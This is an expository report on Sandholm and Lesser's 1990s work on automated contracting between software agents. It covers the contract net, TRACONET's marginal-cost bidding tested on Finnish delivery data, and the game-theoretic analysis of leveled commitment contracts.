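# Tuomas Sandholm's 1990s research on automated negotiation and contracts between software agents

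## Task trading between software agents before and after 1990

In automated negotiation, computer programs called agents find and settle contracts, each making decisions for the person or firm that owns it, such as a freight company. During the 1990s the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm, partly with Victor Lesser of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, studied how agents with separate owners can trade tasks and make contracts without a central planner. Sandholm built a working system, TRACONET, in which the agents of delivery centres paid one another to take on deliveries. He and Lesser also developed a theory of contracts that either side can leave by paying a sum fixed in advance. In 1999 he wrote a textbook chapter that covered contracting along with auctions, voting and coalitions.

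Haulage firms often have deliveries to make in overlapping territories. One firm's lorry may already pass another firm's customer, and could drop off the parcel for much less than the firm that took the order. Independent firms have no central planner who knows all their routes, vehicles and costs and could look for the cheapest way to share out the deliveries. Each firm knows only its own costs and may want to control who else learns them. In his chapter in Gerhard Weiss's *Multiagent Systems* (1999), Sandholm adds that a central mediator can become a bottleneck and that its failure can stop the whole system. Orders also keep arriving while the lorries are on the road. Sandholm (1993) argued in his conference paper on TRACONET that contracting has the most to offer over central planning in day-to-day decisions like these, where conditions keep changing.

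### The contract net

Reid Smith, of the Defence Research Establishment Atlantic in Nova Scotia, had already designed a way for computers to hand out tasks without a central controller. He introduced it in a one-page conference paper, *The Contract Net* (1977), described it in a longer paper, *A Framework for Distributed Problem Solving* (1979), and specified it fully in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980). Smith wanted to solve what he called the connection problem, in which a processor, or node, with a task to hand out has to find an idle node suited to it, and an idle node has to find a suitable task.

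A node with a task becomes its manager and broadcasts an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, what a bid should contain, and a deadline. Each node that meets the conditions ranks the task against the other announcements it has received. Once idle, it can bid on one of them by sending the manager a description of its relevant capabilities. The manager ranks the bids as they arrive. It can award the task as soon as a bid is satisfactory or wait for the deadline, and if no bids come, it can announce the task again. The winner may split the task and announce the parts, so one node can manage some tasks while it carries out others.

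Bids are binding. A node with several outstanding bids may win all of them, in which case it queues the tasks in the order it receives them. Smith accepted the uneven load that could result because letting nodes refuse awards would have added at least one message per transaction.

He demonstrated the protocol on a simulated network of sensors and processors that had to maintain a map of vehicle traffic over a large area. In his example, node 25, which has computing power but no sensors, announces that it needs signal data from its own area. Each sensor node compares the announcements it has heard and bids to the nearest manager just before that manager's deadline. Node 42 sends its position and a list of its three sensors, two of type S and one of type T, and node 25 awards it a contract for the two S sensors. Managers choose among bids to get a good spread of positions and sensor types.

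Sandholm names acoustic sensing as the protocol's initial application. This fairly describes its first substantial use, though Smith's *Contract Net Code and Sample Output Interlisp Dec 1978* also includes a set-up for the N-queens puzzle, which involves placing N chess queens on a board so that none attacks another.

Smith called the node that does the work the contractor, and so did Sandholm in 1993. In their later papers, Sandholm and Lesser called the party that pays to have a task done the contractor and the party that does it the contractee. The rest of this report uses the later meanings.

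### What Smith left open

The contract net has no general rule for what to bid. Smith left the ranking of announcements and bids to the user, who had to write a procedure for each type of task. For the sensors, a suitable procedure was to rank by distance to the manager. In an earlier system, the Distributed Computing System, a bid was a single number, the machine's spare memory. Smith thought a single number could not describe a task or a node well enough. He wrote that using a numerical priority means assuming that all nodes agree on which tasks are important and that importance fits on one scale. His protocol could therefore carry almost any kind of bid, but it did not help a freight company decide whether to ask 50 or 500 for a delivery. Vidal's teaching slides, *Contract Net Task Allocation*, also note that the standard protocol does not specify how much an agent should bid.

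It also did not deal with agents whose interests conflict, a deliberate omission. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, a 1981 memo by Davis and Smith, treated cooperation as "benevolent problem solving behavior" among systems willing to accommodate one another. Davis and Smith explicitly set aside the problem of enforcing compromise between parties that might be incompatible. This is a reasonable choice for a sensor network built for one purpose.

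The contractor could cancel a task at any time by sending a termination message. The contractee then stopped work and cancelled everything it had subcontracted, and nobody paid for the wasted effort. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, point out that this was possible only because the loss did not matter to the contractee. A freight company that had already sent out a lorry, for example, would lose money if the job were cancelled without compensation.

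By 1992 other researchers had begun to use prices to allocate tasks and resources. Sandholm discusses two such schemes, Wellman's for transport planning and Kuwabara and Ishida's for distributing resources. Both repeat rounds of bidding until they reach an equilibrium. Wellman has buyers bid for quantities of similar items and assumes that buying one type does not affect the value of another. Deliveries do not fit this approach well, because each one is different and its cost depends on what else is on the lorry.

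### Tasks, costs and prices

Sandholm's chapter in Weiss formally defines a task allocation problem as a set of tasks, a set of agents, a cost for each agent and each subset of the tasks, and a starting allocation that gives every task to exactly one agent. The cost to agent i of handling the set of tasks S is c(i, S), which may be infinite if the agent cannot handle that set.

The definition assigns a cost to each set of tasks because the cost of one task can depend on the others. Two parcels for the same street cost little more to deliver than one, while two urgent parcels for opposite ends of the country may need two lorries. Using sets also makes the problem large, since twenty deliveries form more than a million subsets and five firms can divide them in about 95 trillion ways.

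Marginal cost gives each agent a way to price a trade without looking at all of these. It is the change in an agent's total cost when a set of tasks X joins or leaves the set S that it already has:

- Cost of adding X: c(i, S ∪ X) − c(i, S)
- Cost saved by removing X: c(i, S) − c(i, S − X)

Suppose a stop adds 12 km to firm B's route and firm A would save 30 km by giving it up. If a kilometre costs both firms the same, both benefit when A pays B any price between the cost of 12 km and that of 30 km. At the midpoint, the cost of 21 km, each firm gains the equivalent of 9 km. At a price of 35 km firm A would be better off keeping the stop, and at 10 km firm B would refuse it. Neither firm needs to see the other's routes. Smith's objection to a single number is also much weaker here, because the firms need not agree on how important the stop is. Each works out a figure from its own route, and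 the figures only have to be comparable in money.

The distance a stop adds depends on the firm's other stops. If firm B later takes on another customer on the same road, the stop may add only 3 km instead of 12, so a trade that made no sense in the morning may be worthwhile by noon.

A contract is individually rational for an agent if it leaves the agent no worse off than it would be without it. For task trading, Sandholm requires that the agent gain. Both parties gain at any price strictly between their marginal costs. Social welfare is the sum of all agents' payoffs. Firm B receives what firm A pays, so the payment cancels out of the sum and the trade raises social welfare by 18 km whatever the price. Among task traders, social welfare is therefore highest when total cost is lowest.

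Adding up agents' payoffs makes sense only if they share a scale. Money provides that scale here, but in general, according to the chapter in Weiss, comparisons of utility between agents are somewhat arbitrary. Pareto efficiency avoids such comparisons because it requires only that no agent can gain without another losing. Every outcome that maximises social welfare is Pareto efficient, but not every Pareto efficient outcome maximises social welfare.

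If agents sign only contracts from which every party gains, each contract lowers total cost, but the agents may run out of such contracts before they reach the best allocation. For example, firm A might have two parcels for a remote village. Giving up one saves it only 2 km, because its lorry must still deliver the other, while giving up both saves 60 km. Firm B would have to drive an extra 40 km to deliver either parcel or both. Moving both parcels would therefore save 20 km in total, but if the protocol permits only one parcel per contract, the firms won't trade, because moving one parcel saves firm A 2 km and adds 40 km for firm B. The existing allocation is a local optimum, meaning that no single permitted contract improves it although a better allocation exists. To reach the better allocation one parcel at a time, the firms would first have to make a trade that increases their combined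 distance by 38 km.

### Protocols and strategies

A protocol is the set of rules for what each agent may do and when, and a strategy is the way an agent uses those rules. Smith could specify both, since he wrote the programs on every node. When agents have separate owners, the designer can only choose the rules and work out how self-interested agents will behave under them. Each agent will choose whatever strategy maximises its owner's payoff, regardless of the total payoff to all agents. The rules of a sealed-bid auction, for example, can limit each bidder to one bid and award the item to the highest bidder at the price it offered, and the auctioneer can enforce this by ignoring a second bid. No rule can make a bidder offer what the item is worth to it, because only the bidder knows that figure.

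The usual tool for that prediction is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium can leave every agent worse off than another outcome would. The chapter in Weiss illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. A player is better off defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. The players then get a total of 2, instead of the 6 they would get if both cooperated.

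The delivery trade has the same problem. Suppose the protocol sets the price halfway between the figures the two firms report. If firm A honestly reports a saving of 30 km, firm B can claim that the stop adds 25 km instead of 12 km. The price then rises from 21 km to 27.5 km and firm B's gain from 9 km to 15.5 km, so honest reporting is not a Nash equilibrium. But if firm A also understates its saving as 20 km, the trade appears unprofitable and both firms miss the gain. An agent that accepts every individually rational contract at its true marginal cost is therefore following a sensible rule of thumb, but it may not be the agent's best strategy.

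### From Helsinki to Amherst

Sandholm began his own system, TRACONET, at the Technical Research Centre in Helsinki, funded mostly by Finland's Technology Development Centre. In a 1999 account, he dated the system to 1990. Aalto University's *Tuomas Sandholm applies game theory in his companies* lists his master's degree in industrial engineering from Helsinki University of Technology and his doctorate in computer science from Amherst. His 1992 master's thesis was about automatic cooperation between dispatch centres. He was at Amherst when the TRACONET paper appeared in 1993 under his name alone. He thanks Lesser and Seppo Linnainmaa, a research professor at the Finnish centre, for their support in the paper, and describes the system as, to his knowledge, the first prototype in which different enterprises work together automatically by such methods.

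Lesser's laboratory had initially focused on cooperative agents. In their history of the laboratory, Lesser and Corkill trace its origins to the late 1970s and to distributed sensing, the same kind of application that Smith used, and say it later broadened its research to include self-interested agents. They list among its results leveled commitment contracts, which either party can leave by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance.

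Sandholm and Lesser developed the theory of these contracts together. They later cited their 1995 paper for penalties negotiated contract by contract. *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, their main proposal, appeared in 1996, the year of Sandholm's doctoral thesis, and analysed agents that manipulatively use their right to leave a contract. Sandholm, by then at Washington University in St. Louis, wrote the 1999 textbook chapter alone. He and Lesser published the full contract theory in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2001 and presented it to the readers of *AI Magazine* in *Leveled-Commitment Contracting* (2002).

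## TRACONET and its test on a week of deliveries

Sandholm (1993), in *An Implementation of the Contract Net Protocol Based on Marginal Cost Calculations*, added a bidding rule to the contract net, which had lacked one. Under this rule, an agent bids what the extra deliveries would cost it. His system, TRACONET (TRAnsportation COoperation NET), has one agent for each dispatch centre. Each centre handles the deliveries from certain factories with its own fleet, whose vehicles have limits on load weight, load volume, route length and route duration. The centres' territories overlap considerably, so more than one centre can often reach the same customer.

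Each agent consists of a local optimiser, which plans the centre's routes and estimates costs, and a bargaining system, which exchanges messages with the other agents. The bargaining system does not depend on any particular routing method, so different firms can use different optimisers, and a human coordinator can supply the figures by hand. Each agent ran as a separate Unix process and shared no memory with the others. Sandholm also considered using one agent per vehicle, but expected so many agents to congest the network.

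### From announcement to award

Before trading starts, each agent plans routes for its own deliveries. It then repeats a cycle in which it bids on other agents' announcements, awards contracts for its own announcements, takes on any deliveries it has won, and sends at most one new announcement. Messages that arrive during a step wait for the next cycle, so an agent cannot get stuck in one step when many arrive.

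In the earlier example, firm A would save 30 km by giving up a stop that adds 12 km to firm B's route. In the simplest version of TRACONET, firm A's agent picks a delivery at random from those that end in another centre's main operating area. It estimates how much firm A would save by dropping the delivery, then announces the delivery with that figure as the maximum price. It sends the announcement only to centres whose area includes the destination. Because announcements are not binding, a poor estimate does limited harm. An estimate that is too low discourages firms that could have done the job profitably, and one that is too high attracts bids that firm A has to turn down.

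Firm B's agent compares the maximum price with its own cost of adding the stop. The stop adds 12 km, which is less than 30 km, so the agent bids the cost of 12 km. If the stop added more than 30 km, the agent would not reply. Each centre may make one binding bid per announcement and cannot see the other bids.

Firm A's agent waits a fixed time so that several centres can respond, then checks that the cheapest bid is still below its own saving. If it is, the agent sends that bidder an award and sends a "loser" message to every other centre that received the announcement. If no bids arrive in the fixed time, the agent waits for the first one until a second deadline. If none has arrived by then, it drops the announcement and sends loser messages to all the centres that received it. Firm A removes the delivery from its routes when it sends the award, and firm B adds the delivery to its own routes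 when it receives the award. Firm B can later offer the same delivery to a third firm.

Sandholm added the loser messages to Smith's protocol. Until firm B hears that it has lost, it must be ready to honour its bid, which affects what it can offer elsewhere. He considered letting bids lapse after a time limit instead. The contractor would then have had to award the contract within that limit, but Sandholm did not know how to set a realistic one, because the time an agent needs to analyse bids depends on how many messages it has received.

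Because bids are binding, an agent that wants to leave the network must first stop announcing and bidding, wait for replies to its outstanding bids, and send loser messages for its own open announcements. It must leave in the same way to replan its own routes, because a new plan would invalidate the costs it has already calculated.

### Approximate costs

As before, an agent's marginal costs set its price limits. If c(S) is the cost of the best routes for its current deliveries S, the agent should charge at least c(S ∪ X) − c(S) to take on a new set of deliveries X, and pay at most c(S) − c(S − X) to hand over a set X that it already has.

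The time needed to find the best routes grows exponentially with the number of deliveries, and an agent would have to find them for every announcement it read. TRACONET therefore uses a heuristic, a quick method that does not guarantee the best answer. To price an addition or a removal, the optimiser inserts or deletes the stops in the current routes and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged.

Heuristic routes are never shorter than the best ones, but the difference in length between two heuristic routes can be too high or too low. Suppose firm B's best routes would be 400 km without the stop and 412 km with it. If its heuristic routes are 420 km and 440 km, it will base its bid on 20 km instead of 12. If they are 420 km and 425 km, it will base its bid on only 5 km. This second bid is too low only compared with the best routes, which firm B has not found, and it need not lose money, because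 the stop adds just 5 km to the routes firm B plans to drive.

### Bidding while other bids are outstanding

TRACONET's agents can have many bids open at once, as in Smith's protocol, because waiting for an answer to each bid before making the next would slow trading. However, the cost of a delivery then depends on which of the agent's other bids win.

Suppose firm B has two other bids open when firm A's announcement arrives. One is for a customer on the same road as firm A's stop, and the other is for a bulky load that would fill the lorry, so that any further stop on that road would need a second one. The stop could then add any of these distances:

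| Other bids that firm B wins | Distance the stop adds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 12 km |
| Customer on the same road | 3 km |
| Bulky load | 45 km |
| Both | 3 km |

If Y is the set of deliveries firm B gains from its other bids, the stop adds c(S ∪ Y ∪ X) − c(S ∪ Y) to its driving distance. The lowest value over all possible sets Y, here 3 km, is a lower bound on the added distance, and the highest, here 45 km, is an upper bound. Ten open bids for separate deliveries would give 1,024 possible sets Y, and each would require solving two routing problems.

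Sandholm calls a bid at the upper bound safe and a bid at the lower bound opportunistic. A safe bidder never loses money on a contract, but it misses some profitable ones. In this example, firm B's safe bid would be 45 km, which is above firm A's maximum of 30 km, so firm B would not bid, although the trade would be profitable in three of the four cases. An opportunistic bidder wins more contracts but sometimes loses money on them.

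In the tests, the agents priced each bid as if none of their other bids would win, a policy Sandholm calls semi-opportunistic. This is quick to calculate and usually a good approximation in a large network, where any one bid is unlikely to win. Firm B would bid 12 km. At a price of 21 km, halfway between 12 km and 30 km, it gains 9 km if it wins neither of its other bids. If it also wins the bulky load, but not the customer on the same road, it loses 24 km. Assuming that every bid will win is no more reliable, since extra deliveries can either reduce or increase the distance a stop adds.

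The contractor has a similar problem when it makes an award. Firm A may have bid for another delivery to the same street. If it wins, its lorry must go there anyway, so handing over the first delivery saves very little. A cautious contractor would therefore compare the bid with its smallest possible saving. Sandholm recommends an upper bound on the saving as the safe figure, but this appears to be a slip, because a high estimate makes a firm more willing to pay.

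Making bids non-binding would only have moved the problem from firm B to firm A. Firm A would have to keep each delivery in its routes until firm B confirmed the award, and its routes could change in the meantime and make the trade unprofitable for firm A. Sandholm and Lesser's later contracts let a party leave by paying a penalty.

Winning too many bids could also leave a firm with more deliveries than its vehicles can carry. Before bidding, an agent checks that it could serve all its customers if it won this bid and every compatible bid still open. The check rarely prevented a bid in this application. In applications where it would often prevent bids, Sandholm suggests that the agent choose the most profitable combination of bids to send.

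The feasibility check slowed the agents down, however. It took longer when an agent had more bids open, so an agent that received many announcements made many bids, became slower, and fell further behind as more announcements arrived. Sandholm solved this by having agents ignore announcements older than a set limit. They lost little by doing so, because a bid on an old announcement would probably have arrived after the award.

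### Deliveries that belong together

Trading one delivery at a time fails in cases like that of the two parcels for a remote village, where giving up one parcel saves firm A 2 km and giving up both saves 60 km. TRACONET's more refined announcers can offer such a pair as a single item. One of their rules looks at a delivery d₁ and a delivery d₂ whose destination is next to it on the same route, and joins them if

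saving from removing both > α × saving from removing d₁ alone,

where α is a constant. With α = 3, the rule would join the village parcels, since 60 is greater than 3 × 2. It would not join two unrelated deliveries that save 20 km each and 40 km together.

The rule takes little computation because it is applied only to neighbouring stops. A centre with 150 deliveries has 11,175 possible pairs and 551,300 possible groups of three. But the rule is based only on the contractor's savings. Two parcels that are neighbours on firm A's route may fit badly into firm B's, and firm B can bid only for the set that firm A has announced. Sandholm suggested counterproposals as a future improvement. He had tested the clustering methods separately, on a problem in which all deliveries started at one factory.

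Sandholm calls an allocation k-optimal if no two agents can make a beneficial contract that moves k deliveries at once. The best allocation must be k-optimal for every k, but an allocation that is k-optimal for one value of k may not be the best, or k-optimal for any other value. The village allocation is 1-optimal, because no single parcel is worth moving, but not 2-optimal. Conversely, if every firm has only one delivery, the allocation is 2-optimal because no firm has two to hand over, but moving one delivery might still save money.

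The firms could have traded the use of vehicles instead of deliveries. When a lorry carries many deliveries, trading deliveries allows finer adjustments, and it can reach every allocation that trading vehicles can. This advantage applies only if the agents have enough time and can move enough deliveries in one contract. Sandholm therefore thought that trading vehicles might be better when speed was crucial.

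### The trial in Finland

Sandholm tested the system on one week of real vehicle and delivery data from five dispatch centres around Finland. One company owned three of the centres and another owned two. Each centre's agent ran on its own Hewlett-Packard workstation. The agents had similar optimisers and started from routes built by parallel insertion, a heuristic that builds several routes at once by adding deliveries to them. They set each price halfway between the announced maximum and the winning bid, so that both parties expected the same gain.

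The totals in the results table appear to be 771 deliveries, 77 vehicles and a saving of 17%. Each agent completed 100 to 200 cycles in 30 minutes, so at one announcement per cycle, the five agents together could make 500 to 1,000 announcements. *Automatic cooperation of dispatch centers in vehicle routing* (Sandholm, 1992), a 69-page research report, presents the experiments in more detail.

He also compared a run in which agents could have many announcements and bids open with one in which each agent could have only one of each. When agents could have many open, costs fell in fewer cycles, but not steadily. Agents sometimes had to accept deliveries that had become unprofitable since they bid, although other contracts made up for some of the loss. Every agent's cost fell steadily in the run with the limit, but the rules did not guarantee this, because an agent could still award a contract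 while its own bid was pending. To guarantee it, agents would have had to wait until their bids were settled, which would have taken even more cycles.

The comparison counts cycles instead of minutes, which favours the first method. Agents with many open bids had more messages to process in each cycle and used longer time limits, so each cycle took longer. The first method's lead was therefore smaller in actual time than in cycles, if it had one at all.

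The 17% saving is measured against the centres' own heuristic routes. Better initial routes might have left less to gain from trading. The figure also does not show how much more a perfect joint plan would have saved, because there was no such plan to compare it with. In *Coalitions among computationally bounded agents*, Sandholm and Lesser (1997) also used real data from five dispatch centres and described the routing problems as too large for any agent to solve optimally with the technology of the time.

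The trial is weaker evidence about self-interested agents. Some of the possible trades were between centres with the same owner, which had no reason to bargain hard with each other. More importantly, all the agents followed Sandholm's pricing rule and none misreported its costs, even though halfway prices reward misreporting. Real firms might therefore have missed some profitable trades and saved less than 17%. Sandholm thought that paying the winner its bid would be closer to real competition. But a firm that bid its true cost would then gain nothing, so it would have even more reason to bid higher.

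Vidal defends marginal-cost bids by citing Adam Smith and arguing that bids will eventually converge to marginal cost. This argument suits a market with many similar bidders better than it suits the Finnish trial, where at most four other centres could bid for a delivery and only those operating near its destination received the announcement. If the cheapest centre could do a job for 12 and the next cheapest for 25, the cheapest could bid 24 and still win.

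The conference paper also mentions no new orders or breakdowns during the trial, although Sandholm considered contracting most useful when conditions keep changing.

### Market prices and auctions as alternatives

Michael Wellman, then at a United States Air Force laboratory in Ohio, had taken a different approach to transport planning in 1992. His system, WALRAS, holds a separate auction for capacity on each link of a transport network. Carriers bid by stating how much capacity they would sell at different prices, and shippers by stating how much they would buy. The auction finds the price at which supply equals demand and posts it. Agents then revise any bids that depended on the old price, and the process repeats until nobody wants to change a bid. In TRACONET, by contrast, two firms exchange a delivery as soon as they agree on it.

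Wellman tried WALRAS on a network of four locations, where two shippers each had to send 10 units of cargo between the same two places in opposite directions. The problem was small enough for him to compare the result with the best joint plan. The quantities on each link were within 10% of that plan after 36 rounds of bidding and within 1% after 72. The total cost was 1,136, compared with 1,143 when carriers charged their average cost instead of the cost of the last unit carried.

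This result is closer to optimal than anything TRACONET could demonstrate, but it depends on much stronger assumptions. Cargo in WALRAS is uniform and infinitely divisible, and the cost per unit rises as a link becomes busier. Agents also ignore the effect of their own bids on prices. Wellman called this a serious limitation and acknowledged that many forms of transport, such as a half-empty lorry, become cheaper per unit as volume grows. He had also not proved that his price adjustments would always converge, and he simulated all the agents on a single processor. TRACONET can handle indivisible deliveries and half-empty lorries, but it doesn't guarantee how close the final allocation is to the best one.

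MARS, a mid-1990s system for scheduling shipping companies' orders, combined contracting with auctions. Its developers used an extended contract net to produce a good first allocation of orders, then improved it significantly with an auction procedure that drew on global information. TRACONET starts from complete routes and improves them through contracts, with no global step. The gain from the auctions in MARS suggests that contracting alone can miss substantial savings, but MARS solved a different scheduling problem, so the size of its gain cannot be applied to the Finnish centres. MARS was also designed for incomplete information. It accepted orders as they arrived and used anytime algorithms, which can return a usable plan whenever someone stops them.

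### Whether TRACONET was the first

In 1999 Sandholm described TRACONET as, to his knowledge, the first distributed implementation of automated negotiation among self-interested agents. Research on negotiation between agents that serve distinct parties began earlier. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) trace it back to a 1985 paper by Rosenschein and Genesereth, and cite further work from 1988, 1989 and 1990. Any claim that TRACONET came first therefore has to rest on its being a working system with agents on separate machines.

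Markets inside computer systems were not new either. Wellman mentions Enterprise, a market-like task scheduler from 1988, and Spawn, which Waldspurger and colleagues described in 1992 as a distributed computational economy. Spawn is the more serious rival because it used a market to allocate computing resources in a distributed operating system. Its paper came out in the same year as Sandholm's research report, so which came first depends on when each system first ran and whether buying computer time counts as negotiation. Wellman describes none of these systems as trading on behalf of separate companies, so Sandholm's narrower 1993 claim, which covered only cooperation between different enterprises, is easier to defend.

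## Contracts that can be left for a price: proofs and simulations

Bids in TRACONET were binding, so a firm could lose money when several of its bids won at once. In 1995 Sandholm and Lesser proposed a broader protocol in which agents also negotiate how firmly each is committed. Lesser (1995) reprinted their paper in *Coordinated Negotiated Search*, his final report to the US Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funded the work.

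### Negotiating the commitment

In the contract net, an agent could answer an announcement only by bidding or staying silent. The 1995 protocol also allows counterproposals, which the two agents can exchange until one accepts or ends the negotiation. Each message contains one or more alternatives, and the other agent may accept only one. An alternative lists sets of tasks and, for each set, the work required, the payment and how firmly each side would be committed. It can have a deadline, or a payment that falls the longer the contractee takes to answer.

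An agent's level of commitment is the sum it must pay to leave the contract. This sum can be constant, rise with time or depend on other events. Every message commits its sender to something, but the commitment in an early message may be too weak for the other agent to accept. The agents then bargain over commitment as well as price. The stage at which an agent becomes committed can also vary between negotiations.

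This flexibility matters most to agents with limited computing time. An agent that calculates its marginal cost too carefully may lose the contract to a faster rival, but if it calculates too little, it may sign a bad contract. If the agent can leave the contract later, it can bid on a rough estimate and do the full calculation only if it wins. It can also skip the feasibility check that slowed TRACONET down, or offer one task to several agents at once and pay a penalty to all but one of those that accept.

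Sandholm and Lesser also tried to reduce message flooding. On a flat-rate network such as the Internet, an agent gains by sending offers to anyone who might accept, although the traffic slows everyone down. Smith and TRACONET restricted who received announcements, but no designer can impose such a rule on agents with separate owners. The new protocol lets an agent demand a fee with each response to its offer, which discourages agents with little chance of a deal from replying. The fee doesn't limit the offers themselves, so in their 1995 paper Sandholm and Lesser suggest charging for each message or having agents punish those that send too many.

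The paper is a design without experiments, and it leaves open how an agent should choose its payments and penalties.

### Why not list the future events?

Game theorists had already proposed contingency contracts, whose terms depend on what happens later. For example, firm B could agree to make firm A's delivery unless B wins the bulky load. Sandholm and Lesser argue that such contracts work badly for software agents. An agent's owners may not foresee every relevant event, or may find it too laborious to program them all into the agent. The events also interact, so a contract may need separate terms for every combination. And if only firm B can see whether its lorry has broken down, it can claim a breakdown whenever the delivery becomes unprofitable.

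A leveled commitment contract lets either party leave for any reason by paying its penalty, so it lists no events and nobody has to verify the reason. In the earlier example, firm B lost 24 km on firm A's stop if it also won the bulky load. If firm B can leave by paying the cost of 10 km, it loses only 10 km. Firm A then has to drive the 30 km itself, but the penalty reduces its net cost to 20 km, less than the 21 km it had agreed to pay.

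### When each side leaves

The contract specifies a task, a price ρ that the contractor pays the contractee, and nonnegative penalties for leaving, a for the contractor and b for the contractee. Once either agent pays to leave, both are free of the task and the price.

In the 2001 model, the contractor later learns v, the lowest price at which someone else would do the task. The contractee learns w, the most that someone else would pay it for the same work. Each agent sees only its own outside offer, but both know the probabilities of v and w from the start. The two offers are independent. Both agents are risk neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoff.

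A contractor that ignored the other side's choice would leave whenever v + a < ρ, and a contractee that did the same would leave whenever w − b > ρ. But if the other party leaves, an agent gets out of the contract without paying a penalty and collects one instead, so each side has a reason to wait for the other to leave.

Suppose that both decide simultaneously, that both pay if both leave, and that the contractee leaves with probability p_b. The contractor's expected payoffs are:

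- If it leaves: −v − a + p_b·b
- If it stays: p_b(b − v) − (1 − p_b)ρ

The term p_b·b appears in both and cancels out. Leaving is better if (1 − p_b)(ρ − v) > a, which gives the contractor's threshold:

v < ρ − a/(1 − p_b)

If the contractor leaves with probability p_a, the same steps give the contractee's threshold:

w > ρ + b/(1 − p_a)

The contractor pays the penalty a whenever it leaves, but leaving spares it the contract price only if the contractee would have stayed. If the contractee leaves half the time, the contractor behaves as if its penalty were twice as large. Each side's threshold for leaving depends on how often the other leaves, so both conditions must hold together in a Nash equilibrium.

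### A worked example

Sandholm and Lesser take v to be uniform between 0 and 100 and w uniform between 0 and 110. The contractor can expect to pay 50 elsewhere, so it will not sign a binding contract above that price. The contractee can expect to earn 55 elsewhere and will not accept less, so no binding contract suits both.

With a price of 52.5 and penalties of 26.25 for the contractor and 30 for the contractee, the contractor leaves if v is below 20.50 and the contractee leaves if w is above 90.24. Without strategic behaviour, the thresholds would be 26.25 and 82.5. Both parties prefer this contract to none because it raises the contractor's expected payoff from −50 to −44.94 and the contractee's from 55 to 59.81.

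Strategic waiting can still keep both agents in a contract that each would be better off paying its penalty to leave. This happens when v is 24 and w is 85. The price and penalties cancel out when the two payoffs are added, so the total is w − v if the contract ends and zero if it stands. By staying, the agents together miss a gain of 61. The average loss can be calculated from the same probabilities.

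| Arrangement | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|
| Binding contract | 0 |
| No contract | 5.00 |
| Penalties of 26.25 and 30, strategic agents | 14.87 |
| Same penalties, no strategic waiting | 17.10 |
| Contract that ends exactly when w exceeds v | 20.15 |

The last row shows what a contingency contract could achieve if both sides could verify both outside offers. The agents lose 2.23 on average through strategic waiting, much less than the 9.87 they gain from having the contract rather than none.

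### When penalties beat a binding contract

The example proves only that leveled commitment can make a deal possible in some cases. A more general theorem covers cases in which the agents could also have signed a binding contract. It states that some leveled commitment contract gives both agents a higher expected payoff than a given binding contract if either of these conditions holds:

- w has an upper limit, and v has some chance of being below the average value of w.
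- v has a lower limit, and w has some chance of being above the average value of v.

The proof for the first condition sets the contractee's penalty so high that the contractee never leaves. It sets the contractor's penalty at the price minus the average of w, so the contractee expects to receive the full price whether or not the contractor leaves. The contractor then leaves exactly when v is below the average of w, and keeps the whole gain. A small increase in the price passes part of that gain to the contractee. The contractor's penalty would be negative if the price were below the average of w, but the contractee would not have accepted a binding contract at that price.

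Because only one side leaves in this proof, the result also holds when only one side's future is uncertain. Suppose the contractee's outside offer is fixed at 55 and v is again uniform between 0 and 100. With a price of 60 and a contractor's penalty of 5, the contractor leaves if v is below 55. The contractee gets 60 either way, and the contractor's expected cost is 44.88 instead of 50. This corrects Sandholm and Lesser's claim in their 1995 paper that leveled commitment could not make new deals possible among risk-neutral agents if only one of them faced an uncertain future.

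The advantage can disappear if the contractee must turn down its other offer before the contractor decides. If the contractor then leaves the contract, the contractee has only a fallback, such as its second-best offer. Sandholm and Lesser prove that leveled commitment cannot help if this fallback is no higher than the average price the contractor finds elsewhere when it leaves. They consider the result narrow because their simplest example needs a fallback of zero or less. A fallback of zero is not unusual in haulage, since a lorry left without work for the day earns nothing.

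### Choosing the rules and the penalties

The agents could also decide in turn, or agree that neither pays if both leave. If the contractee decides first and stays, the contractor can no longer gain by waiting for it to leave, so it uses its ordinary threshold. The contractee becomes more reluctant to leave, because leaving first gives up any chance of collecting the contractor's penalty. With the example's price and penalties, its threshold rises from 90.24 to 102.52.

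If neither pays when both leave, the thresholds are 19.03 and 88.67. Sandholm and Lesser state that, for a given chance of the contractor leaving, the contractee is least reluctant to leave under this rule. Their formulas support this only if the contractee's penalty is at least as large as the contractor's. In the example, the contractor has the smaller penalty and is more reluctant under this rule than when both pay.

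In *Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts* (1999), Sandholm, Sikka and Norden gave methods for calculating a given contract's thresholds and for finding the best price and penalties. They offered the calculation as a web service and extended it to contracts among more than two agents. In the example, keeping the price at 52.5 but changing the penalties to about 11.6 and 9.4 moves the thresholds to 33.3 and 66.7 and raises the expected total from 14.87 to 18.47. Both agents do better than with the original penalties, with expected payoffs of about −44.43 and 62.90.

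In *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts*, Sandholm and Zhou (1999) proved that the choice of rule does not affect the agents' total gain once the price and penalties are optimal for each rule. They also showed that the agents can divide this gain in any proportion without reducing it, provided they bargain over the price first and then fit the penalties to it. If they fix the penalties first, some divisions reduce the total. The equivalence fails for agents that are not risk neutral.

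Designers therefore have to choose between the rules on other grounds. When both agents have good outside offers, they pay two penalties if both must pay, one if they decide in turn, and none if their departures cancel out. Sandholm and Lesser still see good reason to have agents decide in turn, because that game always has a single equilibrium, while simultaneous decisions can have several.

Simultaneous decisions also create a practical problem, since each agent would like to announce its choice last. If the other announces that it is leaving, the agent that waited can claim that it meant to stay, and so collect the penalty. To prevent this, each agent can encrypt its decision, send it, and release the key only after receiving the other's encrypted decision.

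### Simulations with many contracts

The theorems cover one contract at a time, but in a network of agents, one departure can make another agent want to leave a different contract. Andersson and Sandholm studied this by simulation. In a 1998 paper on agents that do not look ahead, they compared several leveled commitment protocols with one another and with full commitment protocols. Their *Leveled Commitment Contracts with Myopic and Strategic Agents* (1998) added agents that do look ahead and tested sequences of contracts. Its 2001 journal version varied how agents met, how they set prices, and how penalties started and grew.

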